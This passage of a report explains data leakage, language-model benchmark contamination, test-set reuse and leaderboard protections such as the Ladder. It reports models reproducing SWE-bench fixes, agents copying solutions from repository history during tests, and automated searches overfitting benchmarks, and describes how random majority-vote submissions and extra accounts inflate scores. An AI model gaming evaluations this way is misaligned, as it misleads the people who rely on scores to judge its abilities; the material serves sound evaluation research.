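Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews in which researchers had checked the use of machine learning in their own field. They found 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 papers with errors, and leakage was among the problems in every review. Their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, extended the list in May 2024 to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Here are some of the reviews on it that report a single type of leakage:

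| Field | Type of leakage | Papers reviewed | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family relations (2001) | No separate test set | 15 | 15 |
| Clinical epidemiology (2019) | Features chosen on training and test data together | 71 | 48 |
| Satellite imaging (2019) | Related items in both sets | 17 | 17 |
| Neuroimaging (2021) | Related items in both sets | 122 | 18 |
| Software engineering (2018) | Later data used to predict earlier | 58 | 11 |

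These numbers don't give an error rate for all of science. The list contains only reviews that found problems, and a single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. But most reviewers read the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound.

They also use "leakage" more broadly than this report does, counting biased sampling of the test set as one of their eight types. In a study on diagnosing autism, for example, the researchers left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest. The score therefore overstated how well the model would do on the general population, but no information had passed from the test set to the model. This is distribution shift, and the fix is a more representative test set rather than stricter separation.

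Kapoor and Narayanan looked more closely at one field, the prediction of civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression for this, and several recent papers reported that complex methods, such as combinations of many decision trees, did far better. Of the 124 papers found in a search, 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12. These four, all published in leading journals, were the only ones that had claimed a clear advantage for the complex methods.

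One of the four papers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had wrongly reused a dataset with its gaps already filled, and the fourth had used features that stood in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected each error and reran the analysis. In three of the papers, the complex methods then did no better than logistic regression. In the other, their advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that led to war than to a randomly chosen case that didn't.

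The leak had also raised logistic regression's scores, but by less, because more flexible methods are better at exploiting accidental patterns. According to the project page, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they kept the test data separate, but they admit that readers can't verify the answers without the code and data.

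Even publication in a prestigious journal doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a leak quickly. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before its leak was discovered.

### Test questions in the training data of language models

A researcher can see everything in a training set of 50 samples, but language models are trained on trillions of words, and nobody reads them all. Automatic programs collect most of this text from the web. Contamination is leakage in which the training data contains test questions or answers, or close copies of them.

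A developer can easily train a model on test items without meaning to or knowing it. Researchers publish a benchmark as a file that anyone can download, and other sites copy it. Papers quote sample questions, and people discuss the answers on forums. The material may even have been online before the benchmark existed, if the questions came from old exams or public software projects.

A model can learn a test answer from an inexact copy of the question. Suppose a test asks, "A train covers 60 miles in an hour and a half; what is its average speed?" The answer would also leak if the model had trained on a solved version that was translated into French or reworded as "How fast, on average, does a train go if it needs 90 minutes for 60 miles?" In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained a model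 on reworded test questions. The model had 13 billion parameters, which was small even then, but it scored about as well on several benchmarks as GPT-4, the leading model of the time. The team also found test items in training text written by other language models, so a developer who avoids the web may still pick up test items from an older model's output.

That experiment was an extreme case, because the model trained intensively on the test. In ordinary training, a question may appear once among billions of documents, and the effect is harder to predict. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two sets of short programming exercises. Models did much better on the exercises most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since a common type of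 exercise could be both well represented on the web and easy.

### The case against SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed public case of contamination concerns SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on the website GitHub. A model receives a description of a bug or a missing feature, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch must then pass all of the benchmark's tests, which the model hasn't seen. Some check that the patch solves the problem, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

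Many of the original SWE-bench problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each problem. In August 2024 it released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported this score with almost every new model. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated. In February it stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests and contamination.

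OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For one problem, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work that the description didn't include. One description covered a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had made three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

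The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, an excellent programmer who lacked it would score at most about 84%. The best models were already close to that ceiling, which may explain the slowdown better than any limit to their ability.

The faulty tests also helped expose the contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 added it after its written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. A programmer who knows Django well might remember that too. But the task was to write the change that had introduced the parameter, so remembering it amounted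 to knowing the fix.

OpenAI then probed its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using GPT-5 to question them. For every problem, GPT-5 had the identification number, the description, the tests and the gold patch, the fix that the project's programmers had made. It had up to 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the problem, and it could change its approach after each reply. Another model judged how much the reply revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answer and might give it away, OpenAI had a second judge check the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples it published.

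All three models reproduced material from the benchmark:

- GPT-5.2 received a problem's number and part of a sentence from its description. It named the right function and produced the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 gave the file and function that a fix had changed, the four lines of code in question, and the programmers' comment above them word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a problem's number and produced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers.

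The Gemini example is particularly hard to explain without contamination, since an identification number contains no clue to the line numbers. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence, because a good programmer could guess most of the fix from the hint that the program shouldn't query the database when the username was missing.

OpenAI's evidence shows that each model had trained on some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems showed strong signs of contamination, or how the models scored on those compared with the rest. Its conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is plausible, especially for the highest scores, where the remaining problems require information missing from their descriptions. The evidence is much weaker for earlier progress, from low scores to around 75%.

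### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which has longer tasks from a wider set of projects. It had run the same kind of probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model had produced a complete gold patch word for word.

Ganhotra reports that in April 2026, less than five months after the recommendation, OpenAI attached a warning to the SWE-Bench Pro score in its own announcement of GPT-5.5, saying that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation. In its notes for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also said its checks had flagged some problems in both benchmarks. Both companies continued to report the scores.

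In July, OpenAI withdrew its support for a different reason, which was that it estimated about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) describes the audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and their reviews gave a count of 249. Most of the faults were familiar from SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that require details the task doesn't state, but some tests accepted incomplete work.

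The audit didn't look for contamination, but contamination could explain some of its results. The best pass rate on the public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 points, even if it solved every sound one. Lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, explain some of this. That leaves about 5 points from tasks with other faults, or between 3 and 4 points by the agents' lower counts. The models may have guessed the hidden requirements in those tasks, remembered them, or found them somewhere during the test.

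### Answers found during the test

Many systems now work as agents, which can search the web, open files and run commands during a test. An agent may therefore be able to look up answers it hasn't memorised.

Web search is the most obvious way for test answers to leak into a system. Many benchmarks are public, so an agent that searches for the wording of a question may find the dataset with its answers, or a forum post with a worked solution. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, found that search agents reached copies of the test data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, for about 3% of the questions in three benchmarks. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The average drop over all the questions was less than half a percentage point, though the effect could grow as agents become better at searching.

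The answer may also be in the test environment. Programmers normally store a project's code with a record of every past change. If the organisers copy a project and reset its files to their state before a fix, the record may still contain the fix, and an agent can display it with one command. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions from these records. Organisers can also leave behind the expected outputs, the grading program or files from an earlier run.

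It isn't always clear what should count as cheating. Programmers look things up all the time, and a test without web access may be a poor measure of an agent that will have it at work. As with suspicious features, one can check whether the information would exist for a new case. For a new fault, there might be a manual or a discussion of similar faults, but there would be no fix to look up because nobody would have written it yet.

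Looking up answers during a test requires a different remedy from contamination. An agent can still search for test questions that were removed from its training data. Disconnecting it from the internet prevents online searches, but the model can still reproduce answers it saw in training. Lookups are also easier to detect, because the organisers can record every search and command and read the log afterwards. Contamination leaves no such record, so investigators have to infer it from the training data or the model's behaviour.

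### Searching the training data

The direct way to find contamination is to look for the test items in the training data. Developers usually search for shared runs of words, called n-grams. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried to remove any training text that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. A bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they compared GPT-3's scores on all the questions with its scores on those that had no overlap. They found little difference for most benchmarks.

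A search for exact runs misses paraphrases and translations. Changing one word in every 13 defeats it, and the two versions of the train question above have no run of five words in common. Shortening the run catches more copies but also more phrases that match by coincidence. The search can also flag too much. Brown and Mann's team found that the passages for several reading tests, which came from public web pages, were in the training data, but the questions about them were not. Yang and Chiang's team suggest comparing meaning instead. In their method, one program finds the training texts most similar to each question, and a language model decides whether any is a rewording. This finds more copies, but it depends on the language model's judgement. Both methods require the training data, which most AI companies keep secret.

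Benchmark creators can make test data easier to find by putting a long random code, known as a canary, in each file. Model developers can then discard every document that contains the code. Outsiders can also ask a model to complete the code. A model could not guess a long random code, so one that completes it must have trained on a document containing it.

If a model completes a canary code, the document it saw may not have been the test itself, because people also quote canaries when they write about them. Failure to complete the code shows even less, because people who copy a question into a forum post will rarely copy the code with it. Developers who remove marked files also do so voluntarily.

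### Questioning the model

An investigator who doesn't have the training data can try to get the model to reproduce test items. In a completion probe, the investigator gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. OpenAI used an elaborate version of this method on the three models.

If a model reproduces a long, arbitrary passage of a test word for word, that is strong evidence that it trained on the passage. Short or predictable text isn't strong evidence, because a capable model may guess it. Failure to reproduce a passage is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on it, since a model can learn from a document without being able to recite it. Developers also train models not to repeat long passages from their sources, which hides contamination without removing its effect on the score. Even a model that can recite a question may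 not know the answer, so to measure how much contamination has raised the score, researchers have to compare it with the score on a rewritten or new version of the test.

Other methods use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) as it predicts text. Ordinary text usually contains a few tokens with low probability, such as a rare name. A method called Min-K% averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage, say the lowest 20%. If this average is fairly high, the model was probably trained on the passage.

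It is hard to decide what counts as a high probability, because some passages are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested several methods of this type on models with public training data. In most settings, the methods were barely better than guessing. They work badly when a model has seen a text only once or twice among billions of others, which is common in practice.

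Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for a threshold by using the order of the questions. Many benchmarks are files of questions in no meaningful order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other, but one that has memorised part of it may do so. The investigator therefore computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random shufflings. If b of the shuffled files are at least as probable as the published one, then

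(b + 1)/(m + 1)

is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme for a model that never saw the file. If the published order beats all of 99 shufflings, the p-value is 1/100.

More shufflings would give stronger evidence, but each requires running the model on the whole file again. Oren and Meister's team get stronger evidence from the same computation by cutting the file into blocks. They compare the published order of each block with shuffled versions of that block, and test whether the average difference is above zero. Unlike a completion probe, the method has a known rate of false alarms, so its results can amount to statistical proof. It worked on a model with only 1.4 billion parameters and on test sets of about 1,000 questions.

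The method works only if the questions' published order is arbitrary. If they run from easy to hard, or follow the chapters of a book, a model may assign the published order a higher probability without having been trained on it. The investigator also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The method detects only copies that preserve the order. It usually missed a test set that had appeared just once in the training data, and it would also miss questions that had appeared one at a time, in shuffled order, or reworded.

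## What happens when a test set is used many times

The developer of the spam filter tested one finished system. On a public benchmark, researchers may score hundreds of systems on the same test items. How much this can distort the scores depends mostly on whether anyone uses earlier scores to build later systems.

### Many systems fixed in advance

Suppose 1,000 teams each finish a filter before anyone sees a score, and the organisers then run all of them on one test set. For a single filter, Hoeffding's bound on the probability of an error of ε or more was 2·exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule that statisticians call the union bound. The probability that any of k scores is off by ε or more is therefore at most

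2k·exp(−2nε²)

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on competition leaderboards, start from this inequality. Setting it to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

For k systems and n test items, the margin of error grows as √(log k / n), so it increases very slowly as more systems are tested. On a test set of 10,000 items, the margin is 1.4 points for one system, 2.3 points for 1,000 and 3.0 points for a million.

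This margin covers all the scores at once, including the highest, so it still applies to the winner chosen afterwards. It also holds however similar the filters are, because the union bound doesn't require their errors to be independent. The margin is cautious, since the best of 1,000 equally good configurations scored only 1.3 points too high on average in the earlier table.

The same formula gives the number of test items needed for a chosen margin. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) start from it in *Quantitative Overfitting Management* to tell developers how large their test set should be. Keeping the scores of 1,000 systems within one percentage point of their true values takes about 53,000 items, less than three times the 18,400 needed for one system.

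### Systems that depend on earlier scores

Now suppose one developer tests 1,000 filters in turn, looking at the earlier scores before building each new one. Statisticians call such choices adaptive. The union bound for 1,000 systems no longer applies, because it requires a list of systems that doesn't depend on the test set. Hardt (2015) writes in *The reusable holdout* that the dependence begins "the moment a team modifies their model based on a previously observed holdout score".

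The developer built only 1,000 filters, but a different random draw of test messages would have produced different scores and led the developer to build different filters. A valid bound has to cover every filter the developer might have built. Hardt calls this the "garden of the forking paths", a name borrowed from the statisticians Gelman and Loken.

Counting the paths is easiest if the developer learns very little from each test. Suppose the only feedback is whether the new filter beat the one the company uses now. The first filter is fixed. There are two possibilities for the second, depending on the first result, then four for the third and eight for the fourth. Ten tests can involve any of 1,023 different filters, so the developer gets the margin for 1,023 fixed systems rather than for ten. Here are the margins at 95% confidence on 10,000 items:

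| Systems tested | All fixed in advance | Each built after seeing whether the last one won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 18.7 points |

With k tests there are almost 2^k possible filters, and log 2^k is proportional to k, so the margin grows as √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n). Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, call this an exponential loss in k. A developer who sees exact scores has even more possible paths, since a score on 10,000 items can take 10,001 values. The same counting argument then gives a margin of 21 points after only 100 tests.

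The developer could avoid the problem by collecting a new test set for every filter. Keeping all 1,000 scores within a point of their true values would then take 1,000 sets of 53,000 messages, or 53 million labels. Methods that need fewer labels, such as the Ladder and Thresholdout, restrict what the developer learns from each test.

A wide margin doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because the counting argument may be too pessimistic. It takes an example to show that errors this large can occur.

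### Winning with random answers

Blum and Hardt give an example in which a competitor climbs a leaderboard without training a model or even looking at the data. Suppose the test set has 4,000 yes-or-no labels, which the competitor can't see. A slightly improved version of their method goes as follows:

1. Write 400 submissions, each with 4,000 random answers, and send them in.
2. Look at the scores. Wherever a submission scored below 50%, flip all its answers, so that a score of 49.2% becomes 50.8%.
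3. For each of the 4,000 questions, take the majority vote of the 400 submissions, and send in the result as submission 401.

The scores of the random submissions have a standard error of 0.79 points. They land 0.63 points away from 50% on average, and after the flips they are all above 50%. Each submission therefore has about a 50.63% chance of being right on any given question. With 400 votes per question, the expected number of correct votes is 202.5, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

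Submission 401 therefore scores about 60% on the test set. On new questions it would score 50%, because the flips carry information only about the 4,000 hidden labels. If the competitor had instead kept the best of the 400 random submissions, it would have scored only about 52.3% on the test set.

The original version discards the submissions that score below 50% instead of flipping them. That leaves about 200 votes and gives a final score of about 57%. Feldman and colleagues give more weight to submissions with more extreme scores, which in this example would raise the result to about 62%.

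With flipping, the gain over 50% is roughly √(k/n)/π while the gain is small, so doubling it takes about four times as many submissions, and 1,600 submissions would give about 69%. Blum and Hardt prove for their own version that, with a probability of at least two thirds, the gain is at least a constant times √(k/n). The counting argument therefore gives the correct rate at which the error can grow.

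Only the last submission uses any feedback. The competitor could have written the first 400 before seeing any scores, so the margin for fixed systems applies to them. For 401 fixed systems on 4,000 labels, that margin is 3.5 points. The last submission's score is off by 10 points because the system isn't fixed. It could have been any of 2^400 combinations of the first 400 submissions, depending on which ones the scores led the competitor to flip. The margin for that many systems is about 19 points, so the 10-point error is well within it.

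Blum and Hardt also ran their version as a simulation, with 12,000 random labels of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The competitor doesn't need to know which ones count. The leaderboard score improved steadily with more submissions, but the final answer did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

With enough submissions, a competitor could recover the labels themselves. Changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rises or falls reveals one label per submission, so about 4,000 submissions would be enough for a perfect score. In principle, fewer are needed. Feldman and colleagues cite a result by the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi that the best strategy for recovering n labels takes a number of submissions proportional to n/log n.

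### A classifier built from noise

Submitting 400 lists of random answers is deliberate, but an honest analyst can make the same mistake by accident while choosing features, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

They generated a training set and a test set of 10,000 items each. Every item had 10,000 features, all random numbers, and a coin toss decided its label. The features had nothing to do with the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst then did the following:

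1. Measure the correlation of each feature with the label, once on the training set and once on the test set.
2. Keep the features whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation for a random feature.
3. From these, take the 500 with the strongest correlations on the training set.
4. Add up the 500 features, reversing the sign of those with negative correlations, and predict the label from whether the total is positive or negative.
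5. Score this classifier on the same test set.

Over 100 repetitions, the reported accuracy averaged more than 63% on both the training set and the test set. It varied by less than half a point between repetitions.

Chance correlations explain the result. A random feature passes the check in step 2 about 5% of the time, so around 500 of the 10,000 get through. These 500 have an average correlation of about 0.015 with the test labels. Each is almost useless alone, but added together they predict the test labels correctly about 63% of the time. Adding the features together works the same way as the majority vote over random submissions.

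Step 2 makes the test useless as a check, even though confirming every feature on held-out data looks like good practice. The features that survive the confirmation are the ones that happen to fit the test labels. If the analyst had chosen the features on the training set only, the test score would have been about 50% and would have shown that the classifier was worthless. Dwork and colleagues note that using cross-validation for the confirmation would not help, because the same data would still be used both to select the features and to judge the result.

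The size of the test set didn't prevent the error either. With 10,000 items, the standard error is half a point, so a score of 63% is about 26 standard errors above the true accuracy of 50%. The earlier example of choosing predictors before cross-validation had only 50 samples, but the same kind of problem persists here with more data because the number of features is large too.

Dwork's team based their experiment on a simulation that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983. Freedman fitted an equation to variables that had no relationship with the outcome, kept the variables that looked promising, and fitted the equation again using only those. The standard tests then showed significant relationships, a result now known as Freedman's paradox. In Hardt's version, a researcher wants to explain blood pressure from hundreds of measurements of what people eat. The researcher picks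 the foods that correlate with blood pressure, fits a model to them, and reports the p-value from a standard test. That p-value is misleading because the test is valid only if the researcher chose the foods without looking at the data.

Freedman used the same data to select variables and to fit them, a practice most machine learning researchers know to be wary of. The analyst Dwork describes keeps a separate test set but consults it before the analysis is finished.

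### How a research community does the same

A researcher can follow the rules, run one system on the test set once, and still report a score that depends on earlier test scores. Most researchers take a published system, change part of it, and test the result. The published system became popular because it scored well on the benchmark, so the new system may inherit choices that were made to suit that test set.

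Suppose a popular filter is right on 80% of a public test set of 10,000 messages. A team changes the filter, which reverses its verdict on 100 of them, and each new verdict is as likely to be a correction as a new mistake. The true accuracy stays the same. The score moves up or down by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 messages, or 0.1 points. If the score goes up, the team publishes, and the next team starts from the new version. If it doesn't, the team drops the idea, and the next team starts from the old version.

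On average, each attempt adds about four messages to the best published score. After 25 attempts the score has risen by about 100 messages, or one point, assuming that each change affects different messages. Readers see about a dozen papers that each report a small improvement. No team looked at more than one new score, and nobody tried to cheat. In practice, some of the changes would be real improvements, but readers couldn't tell these from the lucky ones using the published scores alone.

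In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) calls this feedback loop the "de facto experimental paradigm in machine learning". ImageNet is the usual example. Feldman and colleagues count hundreds of published results on its 50,000 test images and estimate that tuning and unpublished trials add thousands more. In his book on benchmarks, Hardt reports that critics worry researchers overfit to benchmarks over time by building models that exploit quirks of the data.

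It is also very hard to count the systems a community has tested. One developer can keep a log, but a community would have to count every abandoned idea in every laboratory. Even a complete count would not measure how much earlier scores influenced each new system.

### Why these are worst cases

The majority vote and the classifier built from noise are worst cases. They prove that reusing a test set can produce large errors, but not that ordinary research does. The √(k/n) rate describes what an analyst could achieve by using every score to fit the test set, and most researchers use scores much less efficiently. Blum and Hardt note that little overfitting occurred in the one real competition they analysed, which had 1,785 valid submissions and 3,600 public test items. Measurements on new test sets for well-known benchmarks give better evidence of how much overfitting occurs in practice.

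One reason is that the demonstrations assume a competitor who knows none of the answers. Real systems get most items right without guessing, so luck can only affect the items they are unsure of. Suppose the competitor with 4,000 questions already knows 3,000 of the answers and has to guess the rest. The 400 random submissions then differ only on the remaining 1,000 questions. The vote gets about 69% of those right instead of 50%, which raises the overall score by about 5 points, half of the original gain.

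Overfitting is also harder when each question has many possible answers. A random answer to a question with 1,000 options is almost always wrong, so its score reveals little about the correct answer. Feldman and colleagues prove that, with m equally likely labels, an attacker needs at least on the order of m times as many submissions to inflate the score as much as with two labels. This result ignores logarithmic factors and holds while the number of submissions is small compared with n/m, where n is the number of test questions.

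Feldman's team tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. Their attacker started with the predictions of a model that was right about 75% of the time. The most effective attack chose only between the model's top guesses for each image, which in the simplest case reduces the problem to two options again. After 5,000 submissions, the score was about 3 points too high. The gain was 10 points in the example with 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, which has the same ratio of submissions to test items. Feldman's team think that such an attack is too elaborate for a well-meaning researcher to carry out by accident.

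The systems that researchers test are also much more alike than random submissions, which limits the inflation as it did for similar configurations of the spam filter. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models from large hyperparameter searches are highly similar, and derives an error bound that accounts for this similarity. The bound gives useful margins in practical settings where the standard bound's would be too wide.

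*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers another explanation. A researcher may see thousands of scores, but the final system is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a learning-rate schedule and a way of cleaning the data. There are a limited number of such lists, so the union bound can cover them all. Suppose the final filter results from 20 yes-or-no choices that the developer could have written down before the first test. There are about a million such filters. On 10,000 items, the margin for a million fixed systems is 3.0 points, no matter how many scores the developer saw.

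That protection disappears if the final system can contain details of the test items. The majority vote is an extreme case, because nobody could describe its 4,000 answers in 20 choices.

The question has become more pressing now that AI agents do some of this research, since an agent can run many more experiments than a person. Agents also make the explanation easier to test, because researchers can record everything an agent sees and limit what it learns about the held-out data. In experiments reported in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, researchers could steer the same agents into overfitting by giving them access to the validation data.

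Agents can also overfit without being told to. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies an automated search that has language models write programs and uses the benchmark score to choose which ones to keep. Leading models produced programs fitted to the particular configurations in the benchmark. In this setting, the overfitting is at least visible in the programs' code.

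## Limiting what a leaderboard reveals

A competitor who can't see the test labels can fit a system to them only through the scores. Organisers can therefore protect a test set by releasing fewer scores, making them less exact, or basing them on only part of the data. All of these limits also take useful feedback away from honest entrants.

### Caps, accounts and rounding

The simplest limit is a cap on submissions. In the majority-vote example, 400 random submissions raised the score on 4,000 hidden labels from 50% to 60%. With two submissions a day for three months, the same method would reach about 57%. With only three random submissions, the gain would be less than one percentage point. But a cap that tight makes it hard for entrants to improve their models, as *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) points out for biomedical competitions.

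A submission cap works only if each team has one account. With ten accounts, a team could make 1,800 submissions instead of 180, enough to reach about 70% in the example. Competitions therefore usually forbid extra accounts, and hosts disqualify teams they catch using them.

Rounding the scores gives limited protection. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt studied it. On 4,000 items, changing one answer moves the accuracy by 0.00025, so rounding to five decimals hides nothing. Coarser rounding makes it harder to recover labels one at a time, but Blum and Hardt prove that the majority vote still works when scores are accurate only to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Few entrants would find a leaderboard that coarse useful.

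### Public and private test parts

Kaggle also divides the test set into a public part and a private part. During the competition, the leaderboard shows every submission's score on the public part. Kaggle hides the scores on the private part until the end, when those scores determine the final ranking. In one competition on predicting photo quality, the public part had 3,600 items and the private part had 8,400.

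Entrants can't tell public from private test items, because Kaggle mixes them in a single unlabelled file and requires a prediction for every item. An entrant who knew which items were private could, for instance, label them by hand. By changing one answer at a time, an entrant can still learn from exact scores which items are public and what their labels are, but this doesn't reveal any private labels.

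The public part is in effect a development set with hidden labels, and the private part is the test set. Climbing the public leaderboard with the majority vote would therefore not help a competitor win.

An inflated public leaderboard can still do harm. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, argues that it tempts inexperienced entrants to overfit and is unpleasant for anyone ranked below a cheater. Chaibub Neto and Hoff's team add that a fake high score may discourage rivals from making a final submission, and that entrants could recover the public labels and use them as extra training data. Another problem is that benchmarks that stay open for years have no last day on which to reveal the private scores.

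### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep the public scores accurate however often a team submits. It works with a loss, such as the share of wrong answers, so lower is better:

1. The organisers choose a margin η.
2. A team submits its predictions, and the organisers compute the loss on the public items.
3. If the loss is lower than the team's published best by more than η, the organisers publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. This becomes the team's new best.
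4. Otherwise, they publish the old best again.

Suppose a team's best loss is 0.200 and the margin is 0.01. A submission with a loss of 0.194 is better, but it isn't below 0.190, so the leaderboard still shows 0.200. If the team then submits a model with a loss of 0.187, the leaderboard changes to 0.190. The team now needs a loss below 0.180 to see another change.

With this margin, the published loss can fall only about 100 times, even if the team submits a million systems. To reconstruct everything the team has learned, one needs to know only which submissions lowered the loss and what the new values were. Blum and Hardt show that for k submissions this takes at most

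(1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η)

binary digits. For 1,000 submissions that is about 1,900 digits, compared with about 13,300 for exact scores on 10,000 items. For a million submissions, the Ladder needs about 2,900 digits and exact scores need 13 million. Fewer digits mean fewer systems that the team could have built in response, so the union bound has less to cover.

Blum and Hardt measure accuracy by the leaderboard error. If L(fᵢ) is the true loss of the i-th system and Rₜ is the published best after t submissions, the leaderboard error is the largest value, over all t, of

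| min L(fᵢ) − Rₜ |

where the minimum is over the first t systems. With a well-chosen margin, this error is very likely to be at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

With exact scores, the error can grow as √(k/n), so the Ladder handles many submissions far better. But it uses the test items less efficiently. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for systems fixed in advance.

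The guarantee covers only the best system so far. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen systems. The Ladder avoids this limit by giving no score to a system that fails to improve on the best.

### Choosing the margin

No fixed margin suits a whole competition, because improvements get smaller as the systems get better. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares the new system, item by item, with the team's previous best, computes the standard deviation s of the differences in loss, and requires an improvement of more than s/√n. This is roughly a significance test at the 15% level.

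In the earlier example of the popular spam filter, useless changes to 100 verdicts at a time raised the best published score by about four messages per attempt. With the automatic margin, which would be 10 messages here, about one change in six would pass by luck instead of one in two, but those that passed would raise the score by more on average. The score would still rise by about 2.4 messages per attempt, so this version slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

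A fixed margin of one point would stop it almost completely, since a change would pass only if all 100 new verdicts were right. The margin would also hide any real improvement of less than a point. Organisers can't avoid this trade-off, because a score that helps honest entrants also reveals something about the test labels.

### The Ladder under attack and on real submissions

Blum and Hardt repeated their majority-vote simulation with the automatic version in place of exact scores. The inflation was then no larger than one would expect from the luckiest random submission. The competitor learns something only when a submission beats the previous best, and each new best makes the next one less likely. Even with no margin, only six or seven of 400 random submissions would set a new record, which is too few for an effective vote.

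They also reran the photo-quality competition, which had 200 teams. The rankings hardly changed. In the top ten of the private leaderboard, sixth and eighth place swapped, and in the top ten of the public one, fifth, sixth and seventh changed places. These differences were too small to be statistically significant.

The rerun shows that the Ladder would have done little damage to the ranking, but it isn't evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because there was little overfitting to prevent. The teams had also chosen their submissions after seeing Kaggle's ordinary scores. With less feedback, they might have submitted different systems, and the rerun can't show whether those would have been better or worse.

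### Ways around the Ladder

A team can defeat the Ladder by opening many accounts. It remembers only the best score of each account, so a team that uses a new account for every submission sees every score. For M accounts, Zheng's error bound is proportional to

(M · log k / n)^(1/3)

so the number of accounts matters far more than the number of submissions.

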